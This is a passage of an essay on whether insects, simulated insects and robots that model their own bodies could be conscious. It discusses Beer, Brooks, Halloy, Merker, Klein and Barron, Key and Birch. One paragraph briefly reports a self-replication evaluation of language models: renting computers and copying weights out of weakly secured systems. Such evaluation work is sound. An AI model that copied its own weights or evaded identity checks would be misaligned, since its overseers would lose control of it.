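The value of food to this simulated insect depends on the state of its body, just as a cold shower is pleasant only when you are hot. So the insect has valence in the sense defined earlier, or at least the part of valence that affects behaviour. If that is enough for feeling, then a program from 1990 felt hungry. Most people would rather say that something is missing. According to the self-other argument, the missing part may be a model that separates the insect from its surroundings.

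### From hunger to a meal

Searching for food, following a wall and wandering all use the insect's front legs to turn it, often in opposite directions. Walking would also seriously disrupt a bite. In general, feeding takes precedence over wall-following, which takes precedence over wandering. Beer and colleagues implemented part of this ranking with simple inhibition, in which neurons that control wall-following silence a neuron that controls wandering.

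Feeding and wall-following needed extra neurons, because neither behaviour should always take priority. If a wall stands between the insect and its food, the insect has to stop heading for the food and follow the wall. The extra neurons change which behaviour takes priority according to the situation. Beer and colleagues describe the result as a consensus among the controllers, with no central module selecting the behaviour.

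They illustrate the whole system with one episode:

1. The insect is low on energy. Its search neuron fires, and it walks towards a food patch at the upper left, whose smell passes through walls.
2. It runs into a wall that stands in the way. Wall-following takes over, and it moves along the edge.
3. It loses contact with the wall and turns back briefly to find it again. When this fails, it starts to wander, because it is now too far from the food for its antennae to register the smell.
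4. It bumps into the wall on the right-hand side and follows that one, getting round a corner on the way.
5. The smell comes within range again. The insect leaves the wall at once and heads for the food.
6. Its mouth touches and tastes the patch, and it eats.

The insect is persistent in the sense that its low energy level keeps the search neuron active throughout. But it has no record of where the food was. It found the patch again because it happened to bump into a wall that led back to it. If the wall had led elsewhere, the insect could have starved near food it had already smelled.

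The simulated insect also lacks many of a real cockroach's abilities, such as fleeing, grooming, mating and learning. Turner's cockroaches learned to stay out of a dark chamber, but this insect would never learn to do so. Beer and colleagues had to tune many of its more than 500 parameters by trial and error. It meets the definition of behavioural intelligence only in part, because it adjusts to changing conditions only in ways that its designers provided for.

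### Choosing without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a more radical conclusion from similar work with real machines. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) describes how earlier robots, such as Shakey from the late 1960s, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route inside the model and then moved. This took extremely long, even with the most powerful computers available and in rooms that the researchers had specially arranged. One robot at Stanford was so slow that shadows shifted with the sun while it was working, which confused its estimate of its own position.

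Brooks built his robots in layers instead. In a simple case, the bottom layer moves the robot away from anything that comes too close. Another layer sends it in a new random direction every so often. A third picks a distant open space and steers towards it, suppressing the random turns. Each layer connects the sensors to the motors without using a shared description of the room. If the third layer breaks down, the robot goes back to wandering and still avoids obstacles.

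In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks reports that robots of this kind ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Such a robot has competing behaviours and no central purpose, though someone watching might credit it with one. Brooks also holds that complete internal models of the world are impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary" for competent action.

This seems to contradict premise 2, which says that flexible choice requires a single self-other model in which options are valued. Beer's insect and Brooks's robots choose among several behaviours, and neither has such a model. A defender of the premise could reply that they don't choose flexibly enough. Klein and Barron think that a fixed ranking of needs is too rigid for an animal, and the layers are close to a fixed ranking. Beer's insect can reverse its ranking when a wall is in the way, but only because its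 designers planned for walls. It also needs only energy, so it never has to weigh food against danger or mating.

The self-other problem also hardly arises for Beer's insect, because the walls and food in its world stay still and there are no other animals. Apart from the steady drain on its energy, its sensor readings change only because it has moved or eaten, so it doesn't need to work out which changes it caused. It has no eyes either, so it never has to deal with an image that shifts when it turns. In a real kitchen, by contrast, a cockroach's antenna may touch a table leg because the cockroach walked into it, or a foot because the foot is coming down.

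Brooks's robots are better evidence against the premise, because they worked in offices where people moved around. But *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a passage in which he says he never ruled out all representation. He objected to traditional representations and to explicit representations of goals, but allowed for partial models of the world. A self-other model could be one of these. A robot that subtracts its own turning from what its camera registers has a partial model of itself, even if it has no map of the office, and some later robots have much fuller models of their own bodies. So premise 2 could be true even if Brooks is right that a complete model is unnecessary.

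In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, David Kirsh (1991) doubted that Brooks's approach would extend very far. As the title suggests, he accepted it for insects but questioned whether it would work for humans. He agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, and that a creature can cope with fairly complicated surroundings without concepts if its senses are tuned to the properties that matter for its tasks. But he argued that such a creature can go only so far, and that certain kinds of perception, among other things, require concepts. This limit does little to support premise 2, because the cockroach may well fall below it.

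The two projects show that premise 2 is too strong. A machine can settle conflicts between behaviours, and settle them differently in different situations, without a single model in which it values the options. Engineers could test whether this still works for an animal with eyes, enemies and several needs by adding a second need and a moving threat to Beer's simulated world. A network of local controllers might still cope, or it might cope only once something like a self-other model appears in it.

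### Attention as a way of learning

Beer's insect never learns anything, and for Bryson that would be enough to explain why it has no use for consciousness. Her argument starts from the fact that thinking takes time. Male mollies, which are small fish, often mate with females of another species, although this does nothing for their own reproduction. The likely reason is that a male who stops to check loses the right females to rivals who don't. If conscious attention slows an animal down, it must have a benefit that makes up for the delay, and Bryson thinks that benefit is learning.

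Her main evidence comes from an experiment by Rapp and colleagues on macaques. The monkeys learned a series of items in a fixed order and had to pick the higher-ranking item of a pair. Younger monkeys took longer when the two items were close together in the series. Old monkeys answered all the pairs faster and just as accurately. But when the experimenters changed which choices earned a reward, only the younger monkeys adapted. In other work, rats could learn a task on a touch screen only if an obstacle in front of the screen slowed them down.

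Bryson interprets the younger monkeys' hesitation as a search for something better, which lasts longer the less certain the animal is. Old monkeys have mostly stopped searching, so they are faster at what they know but unable to notice that the rules have changed. She compares conscious attention to a searchlight and thinks much action selection would work the same way without it, only faster.

A machine that has to learn but can't keep up with everything around it must choose what to attend to. Bryson suggests it should concentrate on whatever it is doing and attend longer to things it fails to predict.

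A machine that fully matched a cockroach would probably be in this position. Real cockroaches learn, and they have small brains, short lives and changing surroundings. So Bryson's account may exempt Beer's insect but not real cockroaches. But she accepts that some learning happens without conscious attention, and nothing shows that Turner's cockroaches needed it to learn.

The connection to experience is the weakest part of Bryson's account. She tries to explain consciousness purely by its function, and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown in the laboratory that a feeling of awareness accompanies the period of search. Even if it does, attention to a task covers only part of experience. An old monkey that picks the right item without hesitating presumably still sees the item and tastes the reward. Her argument likewise doesn't rule out that a machine without Bryson's searchlight might experience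 something. It does undermine the inference from choosing actions to being conscious, because her account allows a choice to be made without consciousness.

### Robots that cockroaches accept

Beer simulated a single insect, but other researchers have put robots among real cockroaches. *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (Halloy, Sempo and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments on groups of American cockroaches in a brightly lit arena one metre across. Two plastic discs, each 15 centimetres wide, hung 3 centimetres above the floor as shelters. Some groups had 16 cockroaches, and others had 12 cockroaches and 4 small robots. Each trial lasted three hours, and there were 30 trials for each combination of group type and pair of shelters.

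Cockroaches recognise each other largely by a blend of oily chemicals on their bodies. The researchers extracted this blend from male cockroaches, put it on filter paper at the same concentration per square centimetre as on a live animal, and wrapped the paper around the robots. The cockroaches then approached the robots and interacted with them much as they do with each other. Tests with unscented robots confirmed that the smell mattered.

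The robots also followed a rule that the researchers had worked out from cockroaches. A cockroach wanders about until it comes across a shelter, and then it rests there for a while. The more companions it finds in the shelter, the longer it stays. In the researchers' model, the rate at which each cockroach leaves a shelter is

θ / (1 + ρ(N/S)ⁿ)

where N is the number of animals in the shelter (with robots weighted by how strongly they influence cockroaches), S is the number it can hold, and θ is the rate of leaving when it is empty, which is lower in a darker shelter. The constants ρ and n determine how strongly company matters. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 100 and n is 2. In a shelter that is one-tenth full, a cockroach leaves at half the rate at which it would leave an empty one. In a shelter that is half full, it leaves at one twenty-sixth of that rate. So a small lead in numbers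 tends to grow until nearly everyone is in the same place.

When two shelters were equally dark, mixed groups of cockroaches and robots made a clear choice in 28 of 30 trials, with 75 per cent of the cockroaches and 85 per cent of the robots ending up together. When one shelter was darker than the other, groups of cockroaches alone settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and 73 per cent of those choices were for the darker one. Halloy and colleagues then reversed the robots' response to darkness, so that they stayed longer in the lighter shelter. Mixed groups now chose the lighter shelter 61 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for cockroaches alone. The cockroaches also influenced the robots, drawing them into the darker shelter in the other 39 per cent.

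Acceptance by an animal shows that a machine gives off the right signals, which can be crude, so it should not be treated as a kind of Turing test for cockroaches. Halloy later worked with chickens. According to Nautilus' *Animals Bow to Their Mechanical Overlords*, newly hatched chicks will form an attachment to nearly any moving object they meet in their first hours, but this is not evidence that the object is attached to them.

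In the experiment's model, each cockroach leaves its shelter sooner or later depending on how dark and how crowded that shelter is. This is enough for the group to reliably end up in the darker of two shelters, although no animal compares them. Premise 2 assumes that an animal choosing between targets has to value them in a common framework, but this much simpler rule reproduces a choice that real cockroaches make. The rule describes when a cockroach moves on but not how it steers afterwards, and it covers only one need. The experiment did not test what a hungry cockroach would do if the food were in the light.

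### Programs that copy themselves

All of Halloy's cockroaches were adult males, so there was no mating, and the robots could not have mated anyway. Self-copying machines exist mainly as computer programs. In Avida, a software platform for studying evolution, small programs copy themselves much as computer viruses do. The copying is imperfect, and a program whose errors help it copy itself faster leaves more descendants.

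In Core World, an early system of self-reproducing programs, the programs copied code into each other until none could reproduce properly. The biologist Thomas Ray avoided this in his later system, Tierra, by requiring each program to reserve a stretch of memory before writing to it.

Avida's programs can also evolve to find their way. Researchers have started with programs that neither moved nor learned and put their descendants on trails of nutrients, which gave cues about which way to go. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (2013), Grabowski, David Bryson (not the Bryson of the searchlight) and colleagues used environments in which the best move depended on earlier events. Programs in one population evolved a way to count their steps. The researchers had not designed the counter, and counting was only indirectly related to reproductive success.

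A step counter is an internal record of the program's own movement, which is a small part of what is required by premise 2, but a car's odometer keeps the same kind of record. The result shows that selection can produce such a record in a program that started without one. This makes it plausible that selection could produce a fuller self-other model in an environment that requires one, but it does not show that experience would accompany the fuller model.

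Modern language models have no such ancestry, but in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute used a set of controlled tests called RepliBench to test five of them on the separate skills they would need to copy themselves. The models could rent computers and copy model weights out of systems with simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

Whether one machine has combined navigation, feeding and reproduction depends on whether simulated machines count. Beer's insect navigates and feeds. Avida's programs do all three in a limited sense, since they move, collect nutrients and multiply. PolyWorld, a simulation that Larry Yaeger described in 1994, comes closer to a cockroach. Its creatures have simple bodies and complex neural circuits, and they compete for food, mate and have offspring in a shared world. But reproduction is easier in a simulation,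 because the computer supplies each new body, whereas a physical machine would have to find the materials and assemble them. Nobody seems to have built a physical machine that does this and also keeps itself supplied with energy in an unprepared environment.

Even if someone built one, its ability to reproduce would be weak evidence of whether it felt anything. A mule usually cannot reproduce, yet it is a much better candidate for having feelings than bacteria, which can. Reproducing does not require much behavioural intelligence either. Simulated creatures with no senses can keep a population going, because evolution can fit their blind movements to the way food is distributed.

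Reproduction could still matter indirectly, through natural selection. Bennett and colleagues start from organisms for which staying alive is good and dying is bad. Avida's programs partly fit this description, since lineages that copy badly disappear, but a program need not contain anything that registers how well it is doing. Beer's insect has an internal signal of how close it is to running out of energy, but it has no ancestors or descendants. PolyWorld's creatures plausibly have both such a signal and a history of selection, but those who think that only living things can be conscious would still deny that they feel anything.

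The view that a creature's feelings depend on a history of selection conflicts with Chalmers's principle that the same fine-grained organisation brings the same experience. Two foraging robots could have identical wiring even if one evolved over thousands of generations and the other was a copy that an engineer assembled last week. They would hunt for crumbs in the same way, and the same signals would pass through them when their batteries ran low. If feelings require a history of selection, the evolved robot may feel hungry but the copy cannot. Chalmers's principle implies that if one feels hungry, so does the other. On his view, an evolutionary history might explain how a robot came to have the right organisation, but it would make no further difference to what the robot felt.

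## The insect brain's model of body and surroundings

Chalmers's principle does not specify which features of an animal's organisation matter for experience. Bjorn Merker, the neuroscientist whose reasoning Klein and Barron extended to insects, traces consciousness to a system in the upper brain stem in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). This region lies beneath the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that most theories of human consciousness emphasise. All vertebrates have such a system, so on Merker's account fish and frogs are conscious too.

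### One simulation of body, world and needs

An animal has to decide what it needs most, which object to go for and which movement to make. These decisions depend on each other. A thirsty animal may settle for food if the only water lies behind a predator, and a high ledge is a poor target for an animal with a hurt leg. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* describes Merker's scheme as a triangle, in which needs can change both the target and the action.

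Merker thinks the brain handles all of this with a single simulation. According to Closer to Truth's *Merker's Midbrain-Centered Reality Space*, the brain simulates a body inside a simulated world, both arranged around an implicit centre, and motivation biases the whole simulation. Merker thinks this arrangement has the essential features of experience: a point of view and things around it, some of which matter.

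The human cortex has about 20 billion neurons but can move the body only through about 100,000 motor neurons. Merker (2013) argues in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* that coherent action through so few outputs requires a constantly updated best estimate of what is out there, what the animal needs and what its body is doing. He thinks structures below the cortex compute this estimate. He suggests the estimate takes the form of a first-person view because it has to suit the system that directs the gaze.

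That system is built around the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, explain that it receives information from vision, hearing and touch, laid out in maps, along with signals about balance and eye position. This allows it to separate movement in the world from the apparent movement caused by the animal's own motion. Correcting for that motion once for all the senses takes less computation than correcting each sense separately. It can also be more accurate, because different senses contribute different information about how the body is moving. The hypothalamus keeps track of needs such as hunger, and the basal ganglia let possible actions compete until one gains control of the body, so no separate module has to read the finished model and select an action.

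### Animals and children without most of their cortex

To show that this system is enough for experience, Merker needed subjects with a midbrain but no working cortex. He cited the movements rats can still make after experimenters remove their cortex. He also studied children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which most of the cortex is missing or badly damaged from birth.

Merker interviewed many of these children's carers and analysed thousands of the carers' emails, as Birch recounts in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. The children turned towards things, seemed to recognise people and objects, and showed what looked like emotion when they met someone familiar, such as a sibling. Doctors commonly regard hydranencephaly as a vegetative state from birth. In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) trace this view largely to an assumption that nobody could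 lose so much cortex and still be conscious. They surveyed the children's main carers to examine it.

Klein and Barron also cite evidence from anaesthesia and brain injury. Many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and structures there become active again as people come round. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, but no part of it seems to be reliably necessary for consciousness itself. Damage to the midbrain has a much greater effect. Klein and Barron conclude that the midbrain supports the capacity to experience anything at all, while the cortex contributes much of what people experience.

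This evidence shows more clearly that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness than that it is sufficient, just as cutting a lamp's cable puts the lamp out even though the light comes from the bulb. The commentary *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007) makes a similar objection. It accepts that a midbrain system is crucial for being awake, but argues that experience seems to need the cortex and the closely connected thalamus. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, adds that nothing the children or the rats did seems to require reflective consciousness. That is probably true, but the cockroach question is about something more basic than reflection.

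### Matching the insect brain to the midbrain

Klein and Barron applied Merker's theory to insects in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). An insect's brain looks nothing like a vertebrate's midbrain, so they compared what the parts do:

| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among its surroundings | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
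| Learning what things are worth | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Registering hunger, tiredness and other needs | Hypothalamus and nearby structures | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Letting possible actions compete | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, the large region that connects the other parts |

The central complex matters most because it locates the animal in its surroundings. It combines information from polarised light in the sky, moving objects and, in cockroaches, touch. In Ritzmann's cockroaches, cells there stayed tuned to a heading even when a foil cover blinded the animal. Klein and Barron report that in fruit flies, an efference copy of a turn cancels the turn's effect on what the fly sees.

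Merker had excluded insects in 2007. He relied on an older view, influenced in part by Brooks's layered robots, that the insect brain only gathers information and the ganglia in the body choose the actions. Klein and Barron reply that small lesions near the central complex can abolish an insect's self-initiated behaviour, much as the jewel wasp's venom does. Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, agreed that their review helps to correct the impression that insects function without central integration.

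Klein and Barron dispute another objection, that insect brains are too small, by arguing that the number of neurons matters only if it limits how the brain is organised. A honey bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 68 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. The human nucleus accumbens, one part of the reward system, is larger than an entire bee brain, but bees do a similar job with clusters of just a few neurons. If Klein and Barron are right, the 78 neurons of Beer's simulated cockroach do not by themselves rule out experience.

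Biologists don't know whether the insect and vertebrate systems evolved separately. If they did, two lineages facing the same problems arrived at the same kind of model, which would be some evidence for premise 2, the claim that flexible choice requires such a model. But some researchers think both systems descend from one in a common ancestor. If so, the two may be alike because they were inherited, and the resemblance is weaker evidence for the premise.

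### Jellyfish and worms

Klein and Barron also think that nothing with a control system as decentralised as a box jellyfish's can be conscious. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and actively hunt their prey, but their nervous system has no centre. Each sense organ adjusts the nearby muscles independently, and the combined effect steers the animal.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* fails for a different reason. It has a centralised nervous system of 302 neurons, can learn and remember, and senses temperature, touch, chemicals, damage and its own internal state. But it can't detect where things are in relation to itself. Starving worms move about more and disperse at random, whereas hungry ants or bees head for places where they found food before. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm's nervous system simply turns information about its immediate surroundings into immediate movement.

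Beer's simulated cockroach keeps no record of where food was, so it is closer to the worm than to the bee. A real cockroach that could remember where food was, as the bee can, would pass a test that the simulation fails.

The jellyfish is a problem for premise 2 because it shows that an animal can pursue prey using eyes and no central model. Klein and Barron could answer that hunting is not enough, and that premise 2 applies only to animals that weigh one need against another in changing conditions. That is fair, but it requires a way to measure flexibility without first looking for the model. Returning to a remembered food source is a reasonable test, because anyone can observe it from outside. However, a cleaning robot that drives back to its charger when its battery runs low does something similar, and Klein and Barron doubt that such robots are conscious.

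### A choice between food and water

Klein and Barron (2025) specify more exactly what problem the model solves. They divide the animal's task into estimating what each available action is worth, picking an action, and revising the estimates afterwards. The phenomenal interface, as they call it, does only the estimating. It rates different actions on a common scale, so that the animal can compare a drink in one place with a meal in another.

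They describe the animal's problem as a multi-objective Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a series of choices. At each step the animal is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward and ends up in a new state. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action. The value of an action is the total reward that the animal can expect from it and from everything that follows:

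Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the multi-objective version, each reward is a list with one entry for food, another for water and so on, so Q is also a list.

The process is nonlinear if the animal's preferences among these lists don't follow a weighted sum. The value of a crumb then depends on what else the animal already has or expects to get, so the animal can't convert every reward into a single number on the spot and treat the problem as if it had only one need. Klein and Barron note that such problems are notoriously difficult and may have no exact solution computable in a reasonable time.

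A small example with invented numbers shows how the best choice changes with the animal's needs. An insect has reserves of energy and water, each full at 12. It can eat a crumb, which adds 3 to its energy and uses 1 of water, or go to a dripping pipe, which adds 3 to its water and uses 1 of energy. The crumb is safe, but a spider sits near the pipe. To keep things simple, the insect looks only one step ahead, predicting its energy, water and chance of surviving for each option. Because running out of either reserve is fatal, it multiplies the lower predicted reserve by the chance of surviving and chooses the option with the higher result.

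| Situation | Energy, water now | Crumb: energy, water, survival | Pipe: energy, water, survival | Results | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insect is hungry and rather thirsty | 2, 5 | 5, 4, 100% | 1, 8, 90% | 4 against 0.9 | Crumb |
| It has eaten the crumb | 5, 4 | 8, 3, 100% | 4, 7, 90% | 3 against 3.6 | Pipe |
| The spider comes closer before it sets off | 5, 4 | 8, 3, 100% | 4, 7, 50% | 3 against 2 | Crumb |
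| It has eaten a second crumb | 8, 3 | 11, 2, 100% | 7, 6, 50% | 2 against 3 | Pipe |

In the last row, the insect accepts a 50% chance of death for a drink it refused when it had eaten one crumb fewer, although the spider hasn't moved. Fixed weights for energy, water and safety could not produce this change. The crumb and the pipe alter the reserves by the same amounts every time, so while the spider stays put, the same option always has the higher weighted sum, by the same margin. Weights that changed with hunger and thirst would solve the problem, but something in the insect would have to set them.

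Klein and Barron think the interface's entries for different needs should stay separate until the insect picks an action, rather than being combined into one number. The entries share a framework of senses, bodily state and memory, corrected for the insect's own movement. Without that correction, an insect that had just turned might react as if the spider were attacking.

Merker sometimes describes the framework as a map with the animal in it, but Klein and Barron think it can take whatever form works for a particular body. To show how little it requires, they borrow an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. If a light moves to the left and the animal brings it back by turning left, the two changes cancel out. Together, these cancelling changes have the structure of a space with the animal at its centre. Klein and Barron say this gives the animal a representation of the world "from here"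 without any concept of itself, so the self in their version of the self-other model is hardly more than a location from which some things are near and others far.

### Whether flexible choice needs the interface

The insect in the example would make the same four choices if it followed a much simpler rule: replenish whichever reserve is lower, but if the spider is close, avoid the water until its water reserve is down to 3. It would not predict anything or compare lists. It would still have to detect the spider and find the pipe, but a separate circuit could do each job, with no common framework.

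Klein and Barron would object that such rules break down in a richer world. They write that the foraging bee faces a problem that may have no tractable exact solution and that "nevertheless, the bee does solve it". But to regularly bring home enough nectar, a bee only needs a strategy that works well enough, and an approximation that takes little computation might do. The difficulty of an exact solution therefore can't show that the bee has sophisticated machinery.

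The bee's long foraging trips are better evidence for Klein and Barron's claim that the insect brain models the animal's body and surroundings. A bee may fly a long way and handle a difficult flower before it gets any food, but it still learns the whole sequence. Klein and Barron cite modelling work suggesting that connections within the mushroom bodies could let a late reward reinforce the steps that led to it. A list of thresholds doesn't explain this learning. Still, a network could learn a sequence of actions without representing the animal as separate from its surroundings.

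Their most persuasive argument for premise 2 is about evolution. An animal controlled by separate rules needs new ones whenever it acquires another need, sense organ or pair of limbs, and each new rule may interfere with the others. A common framework can take in the new information without being rebuilt. The central complex has changed little across the insects, and other arthropods have one too, even though the bodies of these animals differ enormously. We would expect this if a shared framework makes it easier for bodies to change.

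The argument makes it plausible that animals which choose flexibly tend to evolve something like the interface. It is much weaker for a machine, because an engineer building a mechanical cockroach needs a design that works for that body, and the design doesn't have to suit descendants that might have wings. The engineer can also test thousands of rules in simulation before building anything. So this part of the theory supports premise 2 as a claim about what is likely to evolve, but leaves open whether a cockroach's behaviour could come from something cruder.

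### Whether the interface brings experience

Even if every flexible forager had an interface, that would not show that any of them feels anything. Premise 3, the claim that having a self-other model and acting on it is enough for consciousness, depends on evidence from humans and other vertebrates. Brian Key, Oressia Zalucki and Deborah Brown challenge this evidence in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*.

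Key and colleagues start with the superior colliculus. They say that removing it from rodents and primates only modestly affects visual awareness, while damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind, although some of these people can still respond to things they report not seeing.

Klein and Barron (2016) had answered a similar objection five years earlier in *Insect consciousness*, a reply to several critics, including Key. They say that losing the visual cortex removes one kind of content but leaves the capacity for experience intact. This is a reasonable explanation of the blindness, since a blind person is still conscious. But they also say that their claim concerns only the capacity, and that other parts of the brain may determine whether it is realised. This is weaker than the claim in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* that the midbrain's representation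 "is sufficient for subjective experience". If the midbrain supplies only a capacity, an insect might have that capacity and lack whatever realises it. They answer that humans and insects process information in fundamentally the same way, so one can't have the capacity if the other lacks it. But this does not show that an insect's capacity is ever realised.

Merker's argument is harder to defend when it relies on children with hydranencephaly. Key and colleagues point out that these children often keep some cortex, which may take on new functions when the damage happens early in life. Merker recorded his impressions of five children but did not analyse brain scans or test the children's senses quantitatively. Turning towards a sound or pulling away from a pinch may also be a reflex. Physiologists have seen many such responses in unconscious animals, in adults under ether and in children who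 lacked the midbrain as well as the cortex.

Klein and Barron reply to this sort of criticism that they cautiously accept consciousness without a cortex in humans, but that their theory doesn't depend on it. They distinguish an animal that has lost its cortex from one that never had one. Following Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, they find it plausible that the mammalian cortex took over jobs that older structures once did. If so, humans could need a cortex to be conscious even though insects don't. That would protect the theory from the medical evidence, but it would also weaken the main reason to think that the midbrain is enough for consciousness, which came from human patients. The more the cortex has taken over in humans, the less we can learn from these patients about what the midbrain does alone.

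Key and colleagues also argue that a brain can map its surroundings without feeling anything, citing the midbrain of fish and the spinal cord of mammals, where maps from different senses of touch converge. The fish are a poor example, because Merker thinks fish are conscious. The spinal cord is a better one, but Klein and Barron never said a sensory map was enough. They require continuous interaction among perception, bodily needs, memory and movement, which a map in the spinal cord doesn't provide.

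Another of their examples is more troubling for premise 3. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, uses forward models, which predict what a movement will do, and people can be conscious without it. So a part of the human brain that consciousness doesn't require predicts the body's own movements, and such prediction is one of the main parts of a self-other model. Klein and Barron can say that this prediction works differently when the brain combines it with needs and memory, but they would then have to explain why combining them makes the difference.

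Key and colleagues argue instead that experience requires the brain to model its own sensory processing, and that a model of the body and its surroundings is not enough. On their account, when something damages the skin, a sensory pathway processes the signal while a forward model receives a copy of the same input and predicts the pathway's response. A comparator subtracts the prediction from the actual response, and the error improves the next prediction. A second forward model, which also draws on information from the rest of the brain, then predicts the first one's output. Key and colleagues argue that the fruit fly lacks the connections for this arrangement and therefore can't feel pain. They consider the arrangement necessary for experience but don't claim that it is sufficient, since all of these stages could run without anything becoming conscious.

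In an earlier version of this idea, Key required networks that observe the brain's own sensory processing. Klein and Barron objected that this came close to putting a second brain inside the first to watch it, and that if a summary of sensory data or a feedback loop is enough, insects already have both. The objection about a second brain is less convincing against the later version, because a predictor and a comparator don't have to watch anything in a sense that needs further explanation. But Key and colleagues derived their requirement from the human cortex, and it may describe only how mammals produce experience.

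Key and colleagues treat the absence of experience in insects as the null hypothesis, the position to hold until evidence overturns it. They do not claim to have proved it. Klein and Barron object to giving one side this advantage. People who demand extra evidence for consciousness usually regard it as an advanced ability, and that assumption is false if experience is ancient and widespread. Klein and Barron are right that a default position shouldn't decide the matter, but rejecting the default doesn't show that the interface brings experience.

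### Birch's dilemma

Birch argues that the trouble with the human evidence extends beyond Merker. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, he describes a "dilemma of demandingness" facing anyone who applies a theory of human consciousness to animals.

Some theories set demanding conditions for consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many other systems, including those for speech, planning and reasoning. The evidence for this is fairly good. Experimenters can flash a picture so briefly, or follow it so closely with another, that people see it on some trials and not on others, and then compare brain activity when people report seeing it with activity when they don't. But insects have no system for speech, and the theory doesn't specify how many of the receiving systems a creature could lack and still be conscious.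 Very simple robots would be conscious if any broadcast were enough, while no animal except humans would be if the full human set were necessary.

Merker's theory requires much less for consciousness, so it applies to insects. But the evidence for it has to come from people who can't report what they experience, such as children with hydranencephaly or patients coming round from an anaesthetic. In one study that Klein and Barron cite, researchers took patients to be conscious when they opened their eyes on request. Birch points out that unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands. We can only infer that these patients felt something by analogy with healthy people who do the same things, which is much the same reasoning people already use about insects.

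He also notes that parts of the cortex were active in those patients. Klein and Barron reply that the activity was minimal and almost entirely in the anterior cingulate cortex. Damage to that area on one side doesn't usually abolish consciousness. Damage on both sides can leave people motionless and silent, but Klein and Barron think there is substantial evidence that even these people are conscious. This is a good answer to the point about the cortex, but it doesn't help establish what the waking patients felt when they opened their eyes.

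In their 2025 paper, Klein and Barron still hold that the human evidence supports a basis for experience below the cortex. They agree with Birch that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, but they think a list of insect abilities will never be satisfying without an account of how the brain produces experience. In their own account, they assume that certain structures are sufficient for experience, and defend this by comparing themselves to the geneticist Morgan. But their assumption is much harder to check than his, because Morgan could breed fruit flies and count which traits their offspring inherited together, while nobody can count experiences in a bee.

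Birch prefers to assume less. His "facilitation hypothesis" is that a cluster of abilities is easier to use in relation to a stimulus when it is perceived consciously than when it is perceived unconsciously. Researchers could look for this cluster in bees, then use brief, masked stimuli to test whether the abilities disappear together while simpler responses survive. That result would suggest that bees have a division like the one between conscious and unconscious perception in humans.

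The method would be less informative about a machine, because an engineer who knew which abilities Birch was looking for could give a robot all of them and make them fail together whenever a stimulus was too brief. Sceptics about insect consciousness, including Adamo, Schilling and Cruse, have asked why a robot with the same abilities as an insect would need to feel anything.

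## Robots that carry a model of their own body

Engineers have built robots that model their own bodies and use the model to choose their movements. If premise 3 is right, some of these robots may already be conscious in the most basic sense. Few people believe that, so anyone who uses the premise to argue that insects are conscious has to explain what the robots lack or accept that they may be conscious too.

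ReaCog, a controller for a six-legged walking robot, is a good example because its designers have described every part of it. Schilling and Cruse (2017) wanted to show in *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* that even a small network can plan ahead. They added a planner to a controller based on experiments with stick insects and tested the result on a simulated robot.

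### Walking by reflex

The robot has six legs with three joints each, so the controller has to set 18 joint angles at every moment. The body's position and orientation can be described with only six numbers, which leaves twelve for the controller to choose sensibly.

Walknet is a reflex system in which each leg has its own controller. As in Beer's simulated cockroach, the order in which the legs should move isn't listed anywhere. In each controller, one network swings the leg forward and another pushes it back. The two inhibit each other, so only one is active at a time. The push starts when the leg touches the ground, and the swing starts when the leg reaches a certain point at the back. A few rules connect neighbouring legs. For example, while a hind leg is in the air, a signal from its controller keeps the leg in front of it on the ground for longer. Walknet can climb over very large gaps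 and keep walking after it loses a leg.

Tight curves are harder because the legs on the inside and outside have to move differently. To handle them, Schilling and Cruse added a network that models each leg in detail and the whole body more roughly. The modeled body works like a puppet. A signal pulls its head in the direction the robot should go, and its legs follow as far as their joints allow. The changes in its joint angles become commands for the robot's joints.

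The same network can also correct a faulty sensor reading, because it settles only into geometrically possible postures. It can predict the posture a command would produce before the robot carries it out, and the planner depends on this prediction.

### Getting unstuck

Suppose the left hind leg has reached far back and needs to swing forward, but the left middle leg and the right hind leg both happen to be standing far forward. If the left hind leg lifts, nothing supports the rear of the body, and the robot falls over backwards. The controller handles this as follows:

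1. A stability detector responds when the command to lift the leg becomes active, before the foot leaves the ground.
2. A switch disconnects the motor commands from the legs and sends them to the body model. The robot stands still while the model moves.
3. Activity spreads from the site of the problem through a layer of units, each of which stands for one available movement. Movements of nearby legs tend to become active first, although random noise varies the order. The controller excludes movements that are already under way or that it has already tried, and the most active of the rest wins.
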